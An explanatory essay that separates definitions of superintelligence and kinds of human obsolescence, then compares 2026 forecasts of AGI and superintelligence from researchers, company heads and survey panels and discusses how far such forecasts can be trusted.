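# When might artificial superintelligence arrive, and would it make humans obsolete?

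## What do "superintelligence" and "obsolete" mean?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Nobody has demonstrated such a system, but some forecasters and heads of AI companies expect one by about 2030. Some of them also expect machines to surpass humans by so much that human work would lose its value and humans would lose their standing. "Superintelligence" and "obsolete" each have several meanings in this debate, and people who switch between them can make the predicted outcome seem nearer or more certain than their evidence supports.

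### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

The British statistician Irving John Good gave the first careful statement of the idea of superintelligence. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than any engineer could, and those machines could design better ones still. He called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Readers tend to forget that condition, but the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge included it when he later quoted the passage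 in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the word "superintelligence". An early version of his definition appears in a message to an internet mailing list. *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998) describes a mind that "greatly outperforms the best human brains" in almost all fields, among them dealing with other people, making wise decisions and doing original science. Bostrom left open what such an intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) instead describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

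A machine that outclassed everyone at everything except writing poetry would meet both of Bostrom's definitions but not Good's, because Good wrote "all". Bostrom's 2014 definition drops the 1998 comparison with the *best* brains. Read literally, it might include a system that is far above the ordinary adult but only level with leading specialists, which the 1998 version rules out.

Bostrom also distinguished three forms that a superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the relevant chapter of his book, summarises them.

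A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would get through a year of nonstop thinking in under nine hours, and the outside world would seem almost motionless to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on problems that divide into parts, and its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, even if it thinks no faster than they do. The usual comparison is with other animals, such as a chimpanzee, which would not produce a legal code even with unlimited time.

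A real system could have one of these forms of superintelligence without the others. A million well-organised copies of a competent but unremarkable programmer might rebuild a bank's software over a weekend, yet never find the key idea needed for a hard proof. Whether such a collective counts as superintelligent depends on how many fields it outperforms humans in and by how much.

Popular accounts use a looser version of Bostrom's definition. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) gives the three-level scale that most newspaper readers will encounter. Narrow AI performs particular tasks, artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches human ability across a broad range of them, and ASI exceeds human ability in essentially every intellectual domain. This definition of ASI omits Bostrom's word "greatly", so it includes a system only slightly better than people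 at everything, which neither Good nor Bostrom would have called superintelligent.

### Milestones short of superintelligence

Forecasters rarely ask about ASI alone. Each group asks about its own set of earlier or related events. AI Impacts, a research project, surveys AI researchers about their expectations. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, produced *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence follows.

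| Milestone | Who uses it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Researchers and companies, with varying definitions | AI does most cognitive work at least as well as humans |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | AI Impacts survey | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | AI Impacts survey | Machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers |
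| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI Futures Project | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Researchers, companies and forecasters | AI is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

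AGI, TED-AI and ASI can be roughly ranked by ability, but the other milestones are harder to place in that order. SAR concerns a single profession, so a system could reach it by being brilliant at machine learning even if it were poor at diplomacy. HLMI and full automation of labour also depend on whether machines can do the work more cheaply than people.

Suppose a company builds a system that far outperforms the best humans in virtually every field of thought, including law, medicine and mathematics, but needs so much hardware that an hour of its work costs $5,000. This system is ASI but not HLMI, because a bookkeeper who charges $40 an hour can still do the books for less. Now suppose that inexpensive software and robots can do every job, but only a little better than the people now doing it. That is HLMI but not ASI, because the margin is too small. The first system might transform mathematics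 while most people kept their jobs, and the second might replace office workers without proving any new theorems.

Reporting a forecast of AGI or SAR as a forecast of ASI adds a claim about how quickly the first leads to the second, and that claim needs its own support.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official name for AI

The United States government has added to the confusion since September 2026. On 22 September, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would replace "artificial" with "super". "Welcome to the new world of super intelligence," he said, as reported by Tom's Guide. A week later he signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order to federal agencies. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House presented the order as replacing one term with another.

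The order's text, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026) printed in full, supports this. Section 3 defines "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as the technologies that federal law already covers under the name "artificial intelligence", although the opening section describes systems that "far exceed" what the founders of the field envisioned. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a legal analysis, traces the definition to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Under that act, AI is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans, and so influences a real or virtual environment. This doesn't require the system to be better than a human at anything, so a spam filter qualifies.

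The order covers official correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents of the executive branch. It does not change earlier regulations or contracts. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a statutory definition reflecting the capabilities in the opening section. The existing definition applies until the president or Congress replaces it.

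The new usage may spread beyond government. In late November, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). A binding rule would probably require formal rulemaking and could be challenged in court on free-speech grounds. If one took effect, company filings might describe an ordinary customer-service chatbot as SI.

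Several commentators objected to the change. Simon Coghlan, who lectures on digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, told the BBC that the name exaggerates what current AI can do, according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* (2026). A more practical problem is that people in Washington now use the term in both senses. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that Senator Bernie Sanders and a colleague in the House have proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, by which they mean ASI. When a White House spokesperson calls the United States "the world leader in Super Intelligence", as RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) quoted her, she means the current AI industry. A politician could therefore support "Super Intelligence" in the White House's sense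 and vote to ban ASI without contradiction. Similarly, an official announcement that super intelligence "is here" may mean only that AI is here.

### Three ways of becoming obsolete

"Obsolete" can mean three things. A person is *technically* obsolete when machines can do what that person does at least as well. A person is *economically* obsolete when their work no longer earns enough to live on. A person suffers a *loss of status* when others think less of them, decisions go ahead without them, or their interests stop counting for much.

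Economic obsolescence does not require technical obsolescence. A program that translates slightly worse than a professional can end the professional's career if it costs a hundredth as much. Many people who earn nothing, such as pensioners and small children, still have the affection of those around them and the protection of the law.

The history of human computers shows how far apart these conditions can be. Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title. Observatories, armies and aircraft laboratories employed people, many of them women, to do long calculations with pencils and desk calculators. In 1946, engineers at the University of Pennsylvania unveiled ENIAC, an electronic machine that performed about 5,000 additions a second. Human computers were technically obsolete at plain arithmetic from then on.

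Not all human computers lost their livelihoods. At the Langley laboratory in Virginia, later part of NASA, they worked alongside the new machines for years, and some learned to program. Dorothy Vaughan, who had run one of the computing sections, became a programmer and taught colleagues to do the same. The occupation eventually vanished, but these women continued to earn a living.

Their status followed a different course. Langley had segregated its Black computers and given them little public credit while it depended on their arithmetic. In 1962, when electronic machines already calculated spacecraft trajectories, the astronaut John Glenn asked that Katherine Johnson, who had joined the laboratory as a computer, check the machine's figures by hand before he flew. She received the Presidential Medal of Freedom in 2015, decades after employers had stopped needing people to do long arithmetic.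 A few celebrated careers cannot show how the average human computer fared, and all of these women could move to work that machines did not yet do. But their careers do show that a machine can overtake people at a task well before they lose their income, and without their losing respect.

The working horse is the less comforting precedent. Railways took over long-distance haulage in the nineteenth century, yet the number of horses in the United States kept rising for decades because they were still needed to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations. Then lorries and tractors took over the short trips and the ploughing, and demand for horses collapsed. Economists disagree about whether human wages could go the same way.

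### The argument in four steps

With these terms separated, the case for human obsolescence around 2030 looks like this:

1. ASI arrives around 2030.
2. Humans and AI can be ranked on one scale of intelligence, with AI far above.
3. A gap that large makes human labour worthless.
4. People whose labour is worthless lose their standing.

The first step is a forecast about ASI in the researchers' sense. A forecast about the government's "SI" or a date for AGI can't replace it. The second step is a claim about measurement. Bostrom's definition mentions many domains, and a system could lead in nearly all of them even if there is no single quantity it has more of. Saying that humans stand "far below" machines assumes that such a quantity exists, or at least that one number can represent performance across the many domains.

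The third step is from technical to economic obsolescence. Whether it holds depends on prices and what people want to buy, as well as on what machines can do. The fourth step is from economic obsolescence to loss of status, which depends on how societies distribute respect and power. An engineer could be right about the first step without having any special knowledge of the last.

Because each step builds on the ones before it, doubts accumulate. If, purely for illustration, the first step has a probability of 80 per cent, and each later step has a probability of 80 per cent given that the earlier ones hold, then the probability of all four holding is about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). The conclusion could still be true if one of the steps failed. People could lose their wages to cheap HLMI that is nowhere near superintelligent, or lose their influence while still drawing a salary.

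## When do forecasters expect superintelligence?

Many of the dates given for superintelligence are for an earlier milestone, AI that matches or beats human professionals. Those dates run from 2027 to about 2050. The clearest recent estimate for superintelligence itself comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In November 2026 he gave it about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if AI companies don't slow down.

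### The forecasts of November 2026

Several forecasts that superintelligence would arrive soon followed a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated in early November that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had in the past, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

The AI Futures Project responded on 10 November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027 and puts the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. This was an abrupt change from three months earlier, when the project reported that its timelines had shortened only slightly, and even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines,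 gave SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

The group worked out its new dates in several ways. One method tracks "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. If AI's research taste keeps improving linearly at its recent rate, SAR arrives in July or September 2027, depending on how the forecasters treat uncertainty in the inputs. Another method uses self-reported estimates of how much AI multiplies the labour of research staff, and gives mid-2028 if growth is exponential. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI has automated gives late 2027.

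The forecasters also ran their existing computer model of AI progress and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median date for SAR in those futures was February 2027. This result deserves less weight than the others because, in August, even the most aggressive version of the model had assigned less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up this large by November. The result therefore rests on unlikely outcomes from a model that had just failed to predict an important development, and the forecasters call their analysis of why it failed "highly preliminary". They used their own judgement to set their headline forecast after looking at all of these results.

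In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released six days later, Paul Christiano gave "something like maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year, on the current trajectory and without a slowdown (Patel, 2026). Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, and once led OpenAI's work on making AI systems do what people intend. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced much of the interview's wording in his AI newsletter (Zvi, 2026).

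Christiano uses "superintelligence" to mean AI systems that are much better than humans at almost everything and that humans would have very little chance of controlling or competing with, which matches the researchers' definition of ASI. His estimate of one chance in three means he thinks the year will probably pass without it. In a lecture in Toronto that month, he said that if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

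Patel had published his own forecast on 13 November. Earlier in the year he would have guessed that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field will follow by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics, where it went from unreliable addition to solving famous open problems in about three years. He argues that AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistent work on well-defined problems.

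Zvi Mowshowitz was more cautious, writing on 18 November that SAR in 2027 is less likely than not, though "not so far under 50%". If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He also worried that some people were starting to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. The next day, in *AI #195*, he wrote that AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year.

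On 27 November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at over 50 per cent. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

The November forecasts are not independent of one another. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest single source. Christiano cited it as the main thing that had changed his view in recent days, and Patel opened his argument with it. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of his essay. If METR has misjudged Anthropic's pace, several of these forecasts will need correcting.

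### What the heads of AI companies expect

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that on the current trajectory the world may be "only a couple of years away from the early versions of true superintelligence", as quoted in The News' *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026). He added that he could be wrong. The headline omits both the "may" and the "early versions". Altman said that superintelligence would, at some point in its development, do better research than the best scientists and run many companies better than their chief executives do. He did not say how much of this the early versions could do.

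Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the phrase "a country of geniuses in a data center". His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running as millions of copies. In February 2026 he gave this a 90 per cent chance of arriving within ten years and expected it within a few years, according to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026). Anthropic had earlier predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but said a more precise one would have been better and that this one would probably turn out wrong.

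Both men have money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic spend heavily on computing because they expect much more capable AI to pay for it, and Anthropic offered its shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Investors who believe that a country of geniuses is a few years off will pay more for a share in the company building it. That doesn't make the forecasts insincere, and Amodei has also called for the industry to slow down, which is unlikely to help sell shares. But neither man has published a model or data behind his forecast that outsiders could check, so the forecasts add little evidence beyond what independent forecasters already use.

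### Forecasters with later dates

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Patel in August 2026 that he expected full automation of AI research and development around 2030 or 2031. His median estimate for when AI would beat every human at any job it tried was about 2033.

The blogger Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. In June 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gave AGI a 25 per cent chance by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. Alexander argues that AI is already clever enough for most office work, but that confusion, hallucination and difficulty staying on task for long periods hold it back. He thinks these weaknesses are shrinking fast enough for AI to surpass humans near the early end of his range. His later dates allow for a shortage of computing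 power, some hidden reason why current AI is unsuited to real jobs, and the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

The latest expert panel gives later dates still. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly questions a panel of AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median answer was an 80 per cent chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

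People can easily drop that condition when they repeat the figure. If the chance of AGI this century is 80 per cent, and half of that chance falls by 2050, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5). Multiplying a group's medians gives only an approximation, but reporting that "experts expect AGI by 2050" still overstates the panel's confidence.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register, make forecasts and revise them at any time. It combines the forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight. On 26 July 2026, the site listed medians of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", each with more than 1,700 forecasters. One requirement of the second question is that the system can assemble a complicated model car, so a program that surpassed every living mathematician would not qualify without a capable robot.

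### Sceptics and their reasons

Sceptics mostly dispute that current methods lead to general superintelligence, or that its arrival would have the sudden effects people imagine, and few offer dates of their own.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, belongs to the first group. He regards large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, forecasters cannot predict when ASI will arrive by extrapolating from these models' recent progress, because someone must first invent a different kind of system.

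The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts much more of the optimists' evidence. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run experiments across many processors. He thinks so many people at AI companies expect AI to overtake them because they see engineering speed up every day. In his view, faster engineering makes it easier to tinker with models without making the models "dramatically different in nature". METR's report came out a month later, but it measured the pace of progress at one company, and Lambert also expects a faster pace, so the report doesn't refute him.

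Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, is more skeptical of the predicted effects of superintelligence than of its predicted arrival dates. His July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul appears in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He takes seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, but argues that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. His argument is therefore compatible with Patel's date.

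One of Patel's readers, who uses AI at work every day, objected that he was not seeing anything like what the essay described. Patel (2026) conceded much of this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He has long argued that current models are less useful because they lack basic abilities to learn on the job, and he rejects the idea that a system such as OpenAI's GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work. His forecast depends on AI automating AI research first and overcoming those limits afterwards. Disappointing results in an ordinary office are therefore weaker evidence against his forecast than they seem, although they do count against the claim that AGI is already here.

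### The forecasts side by side

In this table, "precursor" means a milestone that falls short of ASI.

| Who | When stated | Milestone | ASI or precursor | Median or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 16 Nov 2026 | AI much better than humans at almost everything | ASI | About 1/3 within a year | No slowdown |
| Sam Altman | Feb 2026 | "Early versions of true superintelligence" | ASI, loosely defined | Perhaps "a couple of years away" | Current trajectory continues |
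| AI Futures Project | 10 Nov 2026 | SAR | Precursor | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | 10 Nov 2026 | TED-AI | Precursor | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Dwarkesh Patel | 13 Nov 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | Precursor | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | AI automates AI research first |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 18 Nov 2026 | SAR | Precursor | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Later if labs or governments slow development |
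| Daniel Kokotajlo | 27 Nov 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Precursor | Over 50% before 2029 | No substantial slowdown |
| Ege Erdil | 27 Nov 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Precursor | About 20% before 2029 | None stated |
| Ege Erdil | 27 Nov 2026 | Full automation | Precursor | Median 2040 | None stated |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Aug 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Precursor | About 2030–31 | None stated |
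| Ryan Greenblatt | Aug 2026 | AI that beats all humans at any job it tries | Precursor | Median about 2033 | None stated |
| Scott Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Precursor | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None stated |
| Dario Amodei | Feb 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | Precursor | 90% within ten years, expected within a few | None stated |
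| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Apr–May 2026 | AGI that beats 90th-percentile professionals | Precursor | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | AGI that beats 90th-percentile professionals | Precursor | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | 26 July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Precursor | Aug 2028 | None |
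| Metaculus users | 26 July 2026 | "First general AI system" | Precursor | Oct 2032 | None |

Several of the shortest forecasts assume that nobody slows development down, and by December that assumption looked less likely to hold. Amodei had published a second essay on pacing AI development, with a five-part plan for legislation. Zvi noted in *AI #197* in early December that OpenAI had proposed a measure of progress that could help companies pace themselves. If governments or companies do slow the work, forecasts such as Christiano's will no longer apply and can't be tested.

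### How far the choice of milestone moves the date

Patel's essay is subtitled "Why I now expect superintelligence by 2030", but its text predicts AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field", which AI could achieve by matching them. Mowshowitz also uses "superintelligence" for SAR and TED-AI. Christiano sets a higher bar than either, requiring AI to be *much* better than people. The three writers' dates for "superintelligence" therefore refer to different events.

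Under a loose enough definition, superintelligence has already arrived. In March 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith argued in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* that computers have long done mental work that humans can't. His example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to fill in any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians proved it in the 1970s by having a computer check a huge number of cases. Now that machines can also read, write and reason across many subjects, Smith considers the combination superintelligent, though he concedes that AI can't yet do everything a person can. He therefore differs from someone who expects ASI in 2035 over the definition rather than the facts.

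Comparing two answers from one person best isolates the effect of the milestone. Greenblatt's medians for automated AI research and for AI that beats everyone at any job are two or three years apart. He also told Patel that once he saw AI fully automating AI research, he would expect the later milestone to follow, probably within a year. The two statements are consistent, despite the different gaps.

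Subtracting one published median from another can make the typical gap between AGI and ASI look longer than the forecaster believes it to be. Suppose, for example, that automated AI research is equally likely to arrive in 2027, 2029, 2031, 2033 or 2035, so its median is 2031. Suppose also that a later milestone follows after one year in three cases out of four, and after twenty years in the fourth. The typical gap is one year. But the chance that the later milestone has arrived is only 45 per cent by 2032 and 60 per cent by 2034, so its median is 2034, three years after the first. The slow cases push the second median back without changing the typical gap.

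Alexander separately forecasts the delay between AI being able to do jobs and employers using it to do them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that it will take less than three years to go from AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them, and a 50 per cent chance that it will take less than ten. He compares this to the personal computer, which took about twenty years to spread after it became invaluable for most jobs. To estimate when AI will affect their own employment, readers may have to add most of a decade to his date for AGI.

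### How much depends on who answers

Different milestones can't explain the widest gap in the table. The institute's AGI has to beat nine out of ten professionals in each non-physical occupation, while TED-AI has to beat the top experts at virtually every task. Any system that qualifies as TED-AI should pass the institute's test or come very close. Someone who gives TED-AI even odds before 2028 should then give the institute's AGI at least similar odds, but the panel's median year is more than two decades later.

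Some of that gap comes from timing, since the panel answered about six months before METR's report. The institute also asks when most of its panellists will agree that AGI exists, and agreement may lag behind the technology. Neither seems likely to explain a twenty-year gap. The groups also differ in who belongs to them. The AI Futures Project consists of forecasters who became known for a scenario about an intelligence explosion, and people who think such an event is far-fetched rarely join an organisation that models it. The institute's panel includes many specialists who have no particular stake in that idea. AI Impacts also surveys a broad group, researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, but it asks them about HLMI and not about ASI.

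Expertise alone explains little of the difference between forecasts. The institute's AI experts and its superforecasters, most of whom are generalists, gave medians only three years apart. Working at a leading AI company doesn't guarantee an early forecast either. Erdil works at Google DeepMind, and his median for full automation is 2040. Forecasts differ most between people whose main subject is rapid AI progress and people recruited by a survey organisation. The forecasts alone can't show whether the first group has noticed something the others have missed, or whether the subject attracts people who already expected rapid change.

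### The disagreement that remains

Erdil and Kokotajlo answered the same question on the same day, with access to the same public evidence, but one said around 20 per cent and the other said over 50. Differences in the milestone or the timing of the forecasts can't explain that gap.

Erdil traces the difference to the "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion that needs no extra computing hardware and little new data from the real world. AI would keep finding more efficient ways to use the same machines, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent, because he thinks the evidence is too weak to support a higher figure. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will probably then accelerate a lot. As it accelerates,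 he expects AI's current weaknesses to disappear, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something.

Someone can therefore accept Kokotajlo's date for SAR and still reject his date for AI that outclasses every expert. Lambert takes a similar position, expecting superhuman engineering soon but not expecting it to lead to general superintelligence. Alexander calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his forecast. He says self-improvement could stall for lack of computing power or "go vertical", and he doesn't think anyone else knows which will happen either.

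Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities is not huge, and that a 20 per cent chance is already high enough to require a plan. Their expectations for 2027 differ much more. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

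## How far can these forecasts be trusted?

Early predictions of human-level AI failed badly. In 1965, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That same year, Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Both men knew the field about as well as anyone at the time, so ignorance of computers can't explain their mistakes.

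In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), they found that forecasters tended to place AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. They also found that experts' predictions were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. The sample was small, and most early forecasters spoke informally about vague targets. Still, forecasts that keep AI about twenty years away for decades are better evidence of how people forecast than of when AI will arrive.

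Recent forecasts do not fit the first pattern. The Metaculus median for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, so the expected wait fell from about fifty years to about seven in only six years. "AI is always twenty years away" is therefore a poor reason to dismiss today's dates. The second finding still matters because, until AGI arrives, nobody can check whether the experts of 2026 predict it better than those of 1965 did.

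### One survey, two dates

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047, and the median for full automation of labour was 2116.

The two milestones ought to arrive at nearly the same time. An occupation is made up of tasks, including any skilled work needed to coordinate the others, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation.

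Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation comes later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey defines it by what machines could do, whether or not employers use them. At one point the review also defines HLMI in an older survey's words, "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a much easier target. Language models drafted most of the review, and its human authors say they corrected many errors in the drafts, but they seem to have missed this one.

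A more likely explanation is that the words "task" and "occupation" bring different examples to mind. Researchers asked about tasks may think of writing code or summarising a document, while those asked about occupations may think of surgeons and judges, and then estimate when machines will master the hardest job on the list. The survey results can't confirm this, but the gap also appeared in the 2022 edition, where the medians were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, 104 years apart. Changes in framing moved answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stayed the same.

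Respondents probably work out a date only when asked, and the way the question is framed affects their answer. Both medians still moved earlier between the two editions of the survey, so the shift toward earlier dates is more believable than either median date.

### Five forecasts from one team

The AI Futures Project publishes its revisions along with its reasons, which makes it unusually easy to check.

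| Date | Milestone | Forecast or change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman AI, as depicted in *AI 2027* | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | About 3–5 years later than in the previous model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Several milestones | Slightly earlier |
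| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Likely in 2027; Lifland's median had been about 2030 |

The first row confused many readers. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, chose 2027 because it was their most likely year, and afterwards added a note explaining that their medians were later. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 8 per cent in 2030, and spreads the rest over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is an 80 per cent chance that superhuman AI does not arrive in 2027. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team complained that several newspapers had exaggerated the delay by comparing its old most likely year with its new medians.

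AI Futures Project's forecast for automated coding did move later, too. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of that delay to the team's new assumption that AI would speed up AI research less than they had previously expected before it could fully automate coding. Eleven months later, METR's report challenged that assumption.

The April revision was based partly on measurements and partly on a personal impression. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for expecting an Automated Coder sooner. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for their work. Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded from new measurements that METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought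 an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his whole revision.

### The evidence behind the November revision

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

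Lifland and colleagues infer that progress is 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would be without it. Adding 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, or roughly 0.7, to 1 gives about the same figure. The same calculation with the lowest of METR's alternative estimates gives 1.08, and an 8 per cent speed-up would hardly justify moving a forecast by years.

Outsiders can't narrow this range much. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence and said that publishing it could help competitors. The redacted material includes METR's evidence that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

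### Learning, overreaction or a weak model?

The August model gave this speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance, which should reduce confidence in the model, though the forecasters don't yet know what to fix. Suppose a reader had thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the model was badly wrong, and a 30 per cent chance of a speed-up this large if it was. If the speed-up is real, the chance that the model is badly wrong rises to about 65 per cent (0.06 ÷ 0.092).

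Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the report should have been so surprising. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, and that many people were belatedly taking this into account. If he is right, November's jump was partly a reaction to old evidence, though he thinks some people also overreacted to new evidence.

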